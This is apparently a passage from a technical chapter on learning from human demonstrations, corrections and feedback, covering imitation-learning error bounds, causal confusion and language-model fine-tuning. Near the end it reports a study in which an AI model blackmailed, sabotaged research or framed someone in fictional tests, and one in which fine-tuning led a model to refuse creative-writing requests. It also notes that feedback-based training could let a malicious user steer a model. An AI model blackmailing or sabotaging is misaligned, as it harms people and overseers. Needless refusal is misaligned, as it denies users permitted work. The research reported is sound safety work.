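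Participants then chose between routes, corrected routes and placed obstacles to interrupt routes, a variation on the off switch. Those who believed the ground was slippery favoured longer, safer routes in their feedback. This effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections wouldn't remove the problem.

Beliefs about slipping accounted for roughly half of the instructions' effect on grass and a third on ice. Some of the rest may have come from people following a hint, since the instructions called the cliff edges either "completely safe" or "dangerous". The trial used demonstrations only as a baseline, before the instructions changed anyone's beliefs, so it didn't test whether the instructions affect demonstrations too. It is reasonable to expect the same effect, since people plan demonstrations using the same beliefs.

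A designer can check for mistaken beliefs by asking people to predict what will happen before they demonstrate. Watching the robot may correct some mistakes, but a cautious person may stop it before seeing that they were wrong. The designer can also estimate the person's beliefs together with their reward. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang showing that a robot that ignores mistaken beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

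### Goals and errors

All these methods assume something about how well people pursue their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour can't reveal a person's goals without an assumption about the planner.

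Someone who always goes round the rug might therefore:

- want a clean rug and plan well;
- want a dirty rug and plan so perversely that they always do the opposite of what would achieve it;
- want nothing at all and follow a fixed habit;
- want to make exactly the moves they make, for no further reason.

Watching the person in more rooms can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation can be extended to match whatever they do there. The problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. Whatever the robot then does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

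Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the fixed habit or the person who wants a dirty rug. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner. The fixed habit is among the simplest explanations, because it requires little more than a description of the behaviour. The person who wants a dirty rug is about as simple as the one who wants a clean rug, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program.

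Their proof covers these comparisons for what they call reasonable programming languages. They argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the fixed habit. One objection is that similar reasoning would undermine physics. Scientists could also divide events into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet favouring simpler explanations has worked well for them. Even so, a simple program could predict a person's behaviour perfectly without showing which part of the program represents their goals.

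Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann-rational model with a positive $\beta$ contains one, because it rules out a person who systematically does the opposite of what they want. But it treats mistakes as random, while real people also make systematic ones.

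Researchers can relax that assumption without abandoning it. One attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a planner that makes random errors and adapts it to fit a person who makes systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) pursues the same idea. Tasks with a known goal, like those Ghosal and colleagues used to estimate $\beta$, also help, as long as people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

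A person's errors can even reveal more than perfect choices would, if the robot understands those errors. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever their goal, so the robot can't infer the goal from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so the robot can infer which one they want.

The simplest remedy is to ask people why they went round the rug. This also assumes that people usually mean what they say, but most designers will find that assumption easier to defend than a theory of every mistake a person might make.

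## Why a policy copied from demonstrations can fail once it acts alone

A robot that uses behavioural cloning copies people's moves without needing to know why they went round the rug. Designers usually test a cloned policy on *held-out* demonstrations, which were not used in training, and call its average error on them the *validation error*. A policy with a very low validation error can still fail as soon as it controls the robot, because its own moves then determine which states the robot reaches.

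### How one slip leads to others

Suppose a robot has learned to copy the 18-move detour. When the box is at row 5, column 7, the robot should push it right, along the top edge of the rug, but it slips and pushes the box down to row 6. No demonstration includes that square. The nearest examples come from row 5, where people pushed right, so the robot pushes right too and dirties three squares before the box leaves the rug. The box is then at row 6, column 10, which no demonstration includes either.

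This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts. The shift can cause further mistakes, which cause more shift. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

The harm depends on how quickly the agent recovers from a mistake. If it has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. The table gives the average number of steps that go wrong under three assumptions about what happens after a mistake.

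| Chance of a slip per step | Steps | Runs with a slip | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | If it has a one-in-five chance of recovering at each step | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 1 | 4.6 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 |

Doubling a task's length doubles the number of wrong steps for an agent that recovers from its mistakes, but almost quadruples it for one that never does. The validation error is the same for both, because held-out demonstrations don't show what the agent does after a mistake.

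### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the person's policy and $T$ is the number of steps. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the person, averaged over the states the person visits. The cost of each step must be between 0 and 1.

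The chance that a run contains a slip is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a run with a slip has at most $T$ more wrong steps than the person's. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on the average number of extra wrong steps. For the three rows of the table, the bound is 100, 10 and 40 wrong steps, well above the true averages even for an agent that never recovers.

The bound holds even if the agent never recovers from a mistake. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length. They also prove a better bound, $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over straight afterwards. A wrong push across bare floor takes the person about two moves to undo,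 so $u$ is small. If the robot pushes the box down a flight of stairs, $u$ is as large as the number of moves left in the task.

The better bound requires a low error rate in the states the *agent* visits, which demonstrations alone can't guarantee. DAgger addresses this by collecting labels for those states.

### Examples of getting back on course

Designers can also make the demonstrations cover more states. One easy method is to add random noise to the recorded states and keep the person's action as the label. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses such copies but acknowledges that they don't show how to recover. In the room with the rug, noise might move a copy of row 5, column 7 to row 6 with the label "right", which would teach the robot to keep crossing the rug.

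It is better to disturb the person's actions during the demonstration. If the controls occasionally push the box the wrong way and the person brings it back, the recording contains real recoveries. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) lists this method, along with collecting recoveries from the agent's own runs, among the traditional remedies for compounding error. Like demonstrations close to a boundary, this is safer in simulation or with tape in place of a valuable rug.

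### When a longer task does no extra harm

Later theory shows that an error bound that grows with the square of the task's length can make cloning look worse than it is. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that the length of the task may have no adverse effect when the policy is trained with the *log loss*. This is the formula given earlier for copying a person's corrections, and it is already the usual choice for cloning discrete actions.

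The quadratic bound treats the error rate per step as fixed, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can lower it. Suppose 200 demonstrations of 100 moves each give the robot 20,000 examples and an error rate of 0.1 per cent. About 10 per cent of its runs will contain an error. For a task of 1,000 moves, 200 demonstrations provide 200,000 examples. If the error rate falls in proportion, to 0.01 per cent, the share of runs with an error is still about 10 per cent.

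This works under three conditions:

- The same rule has to govern the whole task, so that the extra examples help the robot learn it. Ten different chores in a row also make a long task, but each brings something new to learn.
- The total amount at stake must not grow with the length, as when a run simply succeeds or fails. If every wrong step has its own cost, the loss grows in proportion to the length, though not with its square.
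- The robot has to be able to represent the person's policy.

Foster and co-authors ask how much the agent loses for a given number of demonstrations, and Ross and Bagnell for a given error rate, so their results don't contradict each other.

### Small errors in continuous movements

Both results measure how often the agent's action differs from the person's. This makes sense for a box-pushing robot with four possible moves, but a robot arm chooses speeds and angles from a continuous range, and its choice will almost never match the person's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a policy learned from $n$ examples comes within about $1/n$ of the right action on average but matches it exactly with probability zero. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, so the bounds give no useful guarantee.

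They prove that small average distances aren't enough either, even when a disturbance to the machine dies out by itself and the person's actions are a smooth function of the state. For some such problems, any algorithm that learns a smooth, simple policy from demonstrations alone can make an error over $T$ steps that is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If the machine is unstable without the person's control, the factor can be $2^T$, whatever kind of policy the algorithm learns.

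The proof uses two machines that look the same in every demonstration. In one version, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by $1.2 + a$ on the first machine and by $-0.95 + a$ on the second, where $a$ is how strongly the copied policy reacts to the deviation. The demonstrators never strayed sideways, so their demonstrations give no information about $a$. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires $a$ to be below −0.2 on the first machine but above −0.05 on the second, so no value works for both.

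The best compromise, −0.125, multiplies the size of the deviation by 1.075 at each step on either machine. A deviation of one millimetre would grow to about 1.4 metres in 100 steps if nothing stopped it. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it wouldn't copy the person.

The researchers also trained policies on a simulated system of this kind. As a simple cloned policy trained, its validation error fell but its behaviour got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settled by itself.

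Rounding actions to a fixed list, as many large robot models do, doesn't solve the problem. The policy can then match the person's rounded action exactly, but the rounding itself adds small errors. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that these errors can accumulate without limit if the system isn't stable enough.

| Result | What it assumes | How the worst-case loss grows with length |
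|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A given rate of wrong actions in the person's states | With the square |
| Ross and colleagues | A given rate of wrong actions in the agent's states, and mistakes the person could undo | In proportion |
| Foster, Block and Misra | A given number of demonstrations, one rule for the whole task and a fixed amount at stake | Not at all |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, a smooth and simple policy, and demonstrations that never stray | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |

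The exponential result describes the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the surrounding states and the person's policy corrects deviations. This is another reason to record recoveries. More complex policies, including those that plan several actions at a time, can also help.

### Why planning several actions at once helps

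In *action chunking*, the robot looks once, predicts its next several actions and carries out some or all of them before looking again. Nearly all large robot models now use it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that a robot making fewer decisions has fewer chances to compound its errors.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot saw several steps earlier. The table gives success rates for some of the simulated tasks, all learned from human demonstrations. In the last column, the robot picks the delay at random at each step.

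| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay worked about as well as chunking, even though the robot made as many decisions as it did with single actions. So chunking can't help there mainly by reducing the number of decisions.

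Lazzati and colleagues give three other reasons. First, the robot had strayed less at the time of an older observation, so that observation looks more like the demonstrations. They prove that in smooth systems, the worst-case growth in error falls from $2^T$ to $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for chunks or delays of $k$ steps. Over 20 steps with $k = 10$, the worst-case factor is 121 instead of about a million.

Second, people pause during demonstrations. One demonstrator opening a drawer stopped for several steps after reaching the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grip. A policy whose only input is the current image can't determine how long the pause has lasted, so at each step it waits or moves with some probability. It can copy the whole pause if the chunk or delay is long enough.

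Third, a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments. This works like combining several policies, which tends to cancel out their individual errors. This effect explains why random delays did much better than a fixed delay on the Tool Hang task.

Chunking makes it harder for an agent to avoid harm. A robot that carries out ten moves without looking won't react if a child steps in front of it during the second move. Delayed policies have the same problem. Chunking also doesn't teach the robot what to do on a rug that wasn't in any demonstration.

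### Learning a by-product instead of the cause

Besides compounding small errors, a cloned policy can learn the wrong rule from good data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera in a car that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. When trained with the dashboard covered, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well. Treating an effect of the person's action as its cause is called *causal confusion*.

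Validation error doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains ten stops of 20 steps each, and the light comes on one step after the driver starts to brake and goes off one step after they finish. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each stop and the first step after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98 per cent accurate. But when the policy drives alone, the light never comes on, so the car never brakes.

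Any record of the agent's previous action can mislead a copied policy in the same way as the brake light. In the 18-move detour, the person changes direction only twice, so the rule "repeat the previous move" correctly predicts 15 of the 17 moves after the first. A robot that followed this rule would keep pushing the box up until it hit the wall.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the three video games, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The policies had almost no validation error with or without it, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed altogether. In Pong, adding it lowered both the validation error and the score.

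They also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which Dequan Wang and colleagues compared a driving policy that received the car's recent positions with one that didn't.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

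Lazzati and colleagues also report that policies with access to a long history usually do very badly, but they attribute this to a shortage of data, since there are far more possible histories than single images. A data shortage can't fully explain the driving result, because it should also have made the policy do worse on held-out recordings. The policy instead made better predictions but drove worse, and copying past behaviour would explain both.

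*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes how the problem persists in cars that learn to stay stopped because stopped cars in the data usually did, and in robot models that link their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, each case has so far needed its own fix, and the only general fix, asking the person again, is labour-intensive. The paper also describes a case in which part of the correct output could be copied straight from the input. Copying was the exact solution to the training problem, so no amount of extra data would have helped.

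### Testing what causes an action

A designer can test whether a feature matters by changing it and observing the result. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the features by hiding random subsets during training. They then look for the best subset either by running the robot with different subsets and recording the total reward for each run, or by asking a person to label the states where the subsets lead to the most disagreement.

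With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, which is more than 16,000 for a simulated hopping robot with 14 features. The researchers estimate how much each feature adds to the result instead of trying every subset. In the hopping task and another where a car has to climb a hill, letting the agent act and recording its rewards identified the right features within tens of runs. Asking a person also helped, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in the hill task and tens of thousands in the hopping task to do as well. But asking a person didn't work in the video games.

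Choosing features by reward is risky when the aim is to prevent side effects. If the robot's reward covers only speed, a set of features that leaves out the rug may well score best, because a robot that can't detect the rug won't lose time going round it. In that case, a person should label the states or score the runs.

DAgger can also correct causal confusion, because it collects examples in which the cause appears without its by-product. When the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the light stays off. The person labels this state "brake", which contradicts the false rule that the car should brake only when the light is on.

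Other methods need less from the person. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each demonstration starts. Because the designer chooses this state, the person's earlier actions can't have caused it. If one of its features is correlated with the person's first action, the person is probably responding to that feature. Under certain assumptions, the method never hides from the agent a feature that the person uses. The researchers tested it on two simple control tasks.

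*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that copy the previous action, so its method needs only recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they demonstrate and trains the policy to attend to the same places. This should help with a brake light the driver never looks at, but less with a by-product of the driver's actions that is in plain view.

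### When the person knows more than the agent

A policy can't copy a response to something the agent doesn't perceive. Suppose that in 5 of 100 demonstrations the person hears a child coming down the corridor and stops the box at the door. The robot has no microphone, so all 100 situations look the same to it. If it has to choose one action, never stopping matches the person most often, in 95 of the 100 cases, and more demonstrations will not change this.

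Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study problems of this kind, in which the learner can't reproduce the person's behaviour everywhere because its senses or body are different. They argue that the learner has to act in the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. If the penalty is 100 for hitting a child and 1 for a needless stop, the total over the 100 runs is 500 for never stopping and 95 for always stopping. Imitation still favours never stopping because it counts both mistakes equally.

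Unequal information also violates the third condition for Foster and co-authors' result, because no policy available to the robot matches the person's. It makes histories more misleading too. If the person slows down before stopping, then in the demonstrations slowing down is good evidence that they heard a child. When the robot slows down for some other reason, it may treat its own slowing as the same evidence and stop in an empty corridor.

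The best remedy is to give the robot the missing information, for example with a microphone. Otherwise, people can demonstrate using only the robot's cameras and sensors, so that they don't respond to anything it can't detect. They will then probably go past the door more slowly, as the robot should.

### Telling the failures apart

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy with low imitation error can still fail when it acts, and that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets. The way a policy fails in test runs is a better guide to what to fix than its imitation error.

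| Failure | How it shows in testing | What a low validation error hides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't recover from a slip | It succeeds from the usual start but fails from a start slightly off the route | What happens after a slip | Recovery examples, or labels on the agent's own states |
| Small continuous errors grow | A tiny push at the start leads to a steadily larger deviation | Whether the robot's movement enlarges the errors | Spread-out demonstrations or action chunking |
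| The agent can't copy a pause | It moves too early or hesitates where people paused | Large errors at a few important steps | Action chunking or delayed observations |
| The policy follows a by-product | It acts better when the designer hides an input | That the by-product predicts the person's action only while the person is in control | Interventions that test causes, or labels on the agent's own states |
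| The person knew something the agent doesn't | People act differently in states that look the same to the agent | Which of the remaining errors are dangerous | More sensors, or practice that shows which mistakes are costly |

Validation error can also mislead a designer who is choosing between versions of the same robot. Many policies output a target position, and a separate controller moves the joints towards it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the risk of failure depends on both the validation error and how much the controller amplifies errors. In a simplified model, position errors are larger with a stiff controller and smaller with a heavily damped one. The controller setting with the lowest validation error may therefore not be the safest.

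Two copies of a policy saved at different points in the same training run can behave very differently. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* cites earlier work in which small fluctuations in training loss accompanied large swings in performance. Designers should therefore save several copies and choose one by running each of them, instead of keeping the one with the lowest validation error.

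## Corrections and demonstrations for language-model agents

A language model that writes emails or operates software is also a policy. Its state is all the text it has to work from: the instructions, the conversation, the output of any tools it has used and the reply so far. Its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its trajectory is the finished reply or, in a longer job, the whole record of messages and tool calls.

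A demonstration is an example answer that somebody wrote, or a complete transcript of a job done acceptably with tools. A correction is a user's edit to a draft, or a message that redirects the agent partway through a task. Approval is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### One edited email

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers. A customer asks about a parcel, and the agent drafts "Hey Sam, your parcel will arrive on Friday." A shop assistant changes this to "Dear Sam, your parcel should arrive on Friday" and sends it. The draft answered the question, but it promised a delivery day that the courier doesn't guarantee, and nobody had told the agent to avoid such promises. Developers can turn this exchange into several training signals.

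| Signal | What the developer records | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The final email, as an example to copy | Which of its words mattered |
| Comparison | The final email is better than the draft | Whether the final email is good enough |
| Cost | Two of eight words changed, a cost of 0.25 | Whether both changes matter equally |
| Stated preference | "Formal greeting, no firm promises" | Whether that was the assistant's reason |
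| Approval | A thumbs-down for the draft, if the assistant gave one | What was wrong and what to write instead |

If the assistant had sent the draft unchanged, the cost would have been 0. A cost of 0 is good evidence of approval only if the assistant read the email first.

### Supervised fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this method is closely related to behavioural cloning, and both use the same log loss. Training on the final email makes "should" more likely after "your parcel" and "will" less likely. It also makes "Friday" more likely, although the assistant may never have checked the day.

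In 2022, InstructGPT supplemented demonstrations with comparisons. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) still describes training on demonstrations and then on people's preferences as the typical way to align a language model.

### Learning from edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) introduces CIPHER, a method that leaves the model unchanged. CIPHER infers the preference behind a user's edits, describes it in plain words, and uses it when the agent writes later responses. It did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The user can also read the inferred preference and object to it.

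In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compare ways of retraining the model. Copying the edited text works badly if users fix only part of what is wrong. If the shop assistant changes "Hey" to "Dear" but leaves "will", the agent learns the more formal greeting but still makes the same promise.

Under their assumptions about users, an agent that copies the edits perfectly closes at least a share $\gamma$ of the gap between its old behaviour and the best behaviour. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that an edit turns a draft into the best possible response. If $\gamma = 0.3$, up to 70 per cent of the gap could remain.

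Treating the edit as a comparison avoids this limit, because it requires only that the edited text be better than the draft. Misra and colleagues use *direct preference optimisation*, which gives each response $y$ to a request $x$ the reward

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Putting these rewards into the comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues gives the probability that the user prefers the edited version, and training raises that probability. This method requires the drafts and edits to cover the kinds of response the trained agent will produce.

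The researchers tested both methods on 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A language model played the user and edited each draft to suit hidden preferences. The "thorough" user applied every preference, and the "partial" user applied only some. The table shows how much a thorough user had to edit the trained agents' responses, as a share of response length (lower is better).

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
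|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparing it with the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and comparing together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained agents during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, copying helped much more with summaries when the edits were thorough. But no method was best in every case. Misra and colleagues favour choosing among the agents during use, because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method, at 0.159. Copying and comparing together had a worst-case shortfall of 0.161, so the two are practically tied.

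They found it hard to train an agent directly on edit cost, so they used it only to choose among the trained agents. A count of changed words would be a poor guide to acceptable conduct anyway, because it would give changing the greeting in the shop's email the same weight as changing the promise, since each is one word.

A person can also mark the specific words they object to. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they liked or disliked and explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite and the version just before it formed one comparison. In the shop's email, one comparison would cover only the greeting and another only the promise. This method worked better than asking people to pick the better of two whole responses or comparing the original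 with a complete rewrite.

### Learning from what users write next

Most users don't edit a chatbot's reply. They send another message, such as "don't promise dates". Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the fact that a model can often respond well to such a message once it has it. They add the message to the original prompt and recompute the probability of each token $y_i$ in the reply the user objected to. The training signal for that token is

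$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the reply up to that token. Suppose "will" had a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.15 with the message in the prompt. The signal is then −1.39, and training makes "will" less likely in similar emails. The signal for "Sam" would be close to zero. The user has corrected one word without marking it.

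In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received strongly negative signals. When the user's next message was an unrelated sum instead, the signals stayed close to zero.

The researchers selected 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback and trained several models on them. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to general requests, and IFEval measures whether answers follow precise instructions.

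| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9 | 81.9 |
| Trained on users' next messages | 46.1 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuned to copy the logged replies | 18.9 | 73.2 |

Copying the logged replies did badly partly because some came from older, weaker models. Users had also expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so fine-tuning taught the model to repeat things people had complained about.

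The larger Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks. With randomly selected conversations, it still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but by less, and did slightly worse on hard technical questions.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined 109 conversations in detail and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but using that feedback to improve a model gave mixed results.

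These benchmarks also mainly measure helpfulness and ability. A follow-up message can be a complaint about a justified refusal, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user, the trained model's replies beat the original's more than 85 per cent of the time, so a malicious user might be able to change a model just as quickly.

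### On-policy distillation

Because fine-tuning uses text that somebody else wrote, a model that continues its own text is prone to the compounding error described earlier. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) presents *on-policy distillation* as a solution:

1. The model in training, the *student*, writes a reply.
2. At each point in that reply, a second model, the *teacher*, computes a probability for every possible next token.
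3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes new replies.

A common version minimises the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at every point:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Suppose that after "your parcel" the student gives "will" a probability of 0.8 and "should" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 1.36. If training brings the student to 0.3 and 0.7, it falls to 0.15. When the student writes "will", the teacher also supplies probabilities for the next word, which may be high for "probably". These probabilities guide the student in recovering from its own mistake.

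This method resembles correction because the teacher gives guidance on situations the student itself reached. It is closest to DAgger, since the student's text continues unchanged while the teacher supplies better choices. But no person takes part, so the method can only pass on standards the teacher already has.

The teacher can be the same model as the student, but with extra information. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' work, that information is the user's next message. *EOPSA* (2026) describes methods that put written safety principles in the teacher's prompt. The student then learns to behave as if its own prompt contained them.

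Some disagreements with the teacher are not worth learning from. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a disagreement may reflect only a difference in style. *EOPSA* found that many of the largest disagreements in safety training were unrelated to safety.

The advantage over ordinary copying is also disputed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that careful training on the teacher's own outputs works equally well. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that merging the weights of several specialised models recovers about as much ability as distillation, though less reliably when the models are small or their skills overlap.

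### Showing the right action or explaining it

Developers can teach a model acceptable conduct by demonstrating it or by rewarding it through reinforcement learning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) examined demonstrations for models that reason at length before answering. One set of safety examples made the models safer, but two others had little effect or made them less safe. Even when the training improved safety, it often reduced the models' reasoning ability.

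According to *EOPSA*, a safety reward in reinforcement learning usually scores a whole reply, so it doesn't show which steps were at fault. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning can carry over to new situations as well as or better than reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable. The examples may therefore matter more than the choice between the two methods.

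In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested what makes an example suitable. They used fictional scenarios in which the agent could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 per cent of tests.

The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the agent behaved properly, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the agent to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The agent still behaved properly in every transcript, but was more likely to explain why. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about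 1 per cent.

In the earlier transcripts, the agent often did not act on the chance to misbehave, but it may not have noticed it. Such examples are weak evidence that the behaviour is prohibited. An explanation shows that the agent recognised the option and why it rejected it.

The most efficient data were transcripts quite unlike the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these transcripts brought the rate to about 1 per cent. Reaching the same rate with the test-like scenarios had taken 85 million tokens. The researchers had the model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

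The extra instructions may have improved the transcripts in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. All the results also come from one company's models and tests. They are still consistent with the main difficulty with demonstrations, which is that many rules can explain the same behaviour. Anthropic gives this difficulty as a reason for another technique, *model spec midtraining*, which trains a model on documents explaining the intended principles before showing it demonstrations of them.

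### Examples that go beyond what the model knows

A demonstration can teach a model to respond in the right style but also to make up details. If a human expert writes an excellent short biography of a minor composer, and the model has no reliable record of the composer's life, fine-tuning on that biography rewards the model for producing confident details anyway. The robot without a microphone had a similar problem, since it had to copy a response to a child it couldn't hear.

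Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know* by splitting example answers into single claims. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model five questions about each factual claim, twice each. A claim counted as known if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. They then fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on answers with different shares of known claims, keeping the prompts and the number of examples that declined to answer the same.

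| Share of factual claims the model knew | Biography claims with evidence behind them | Refusals out of 500 biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Examples in which half the claims were unknown did about as much harm as examples in which all of them were. The improvement at 100 per cent came with many more refusals and fewer correct claims in total. Teaching a model not to guess can also teach it to decline things it could do. In a related experiment, training on known claims led the model to refuse 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

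Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a model on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. Training only on known facts caused no such fall. Penalizing drift from an earlier copy of the model limited the loss to about 2 points and still let the model learn the new facts.

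They attribute the damage to interference between similar memories. Facts about invented places with realistic names disrupted the model's knowledge of real cities, while up to a million facts about random codes had almost no effect. If the damage came only from a habit of answering, both kinds of new fact should have done similar harm. This doesn't rule out such a habit in Becker and colleagues' experiment, which concerned claims the model had never learned well.

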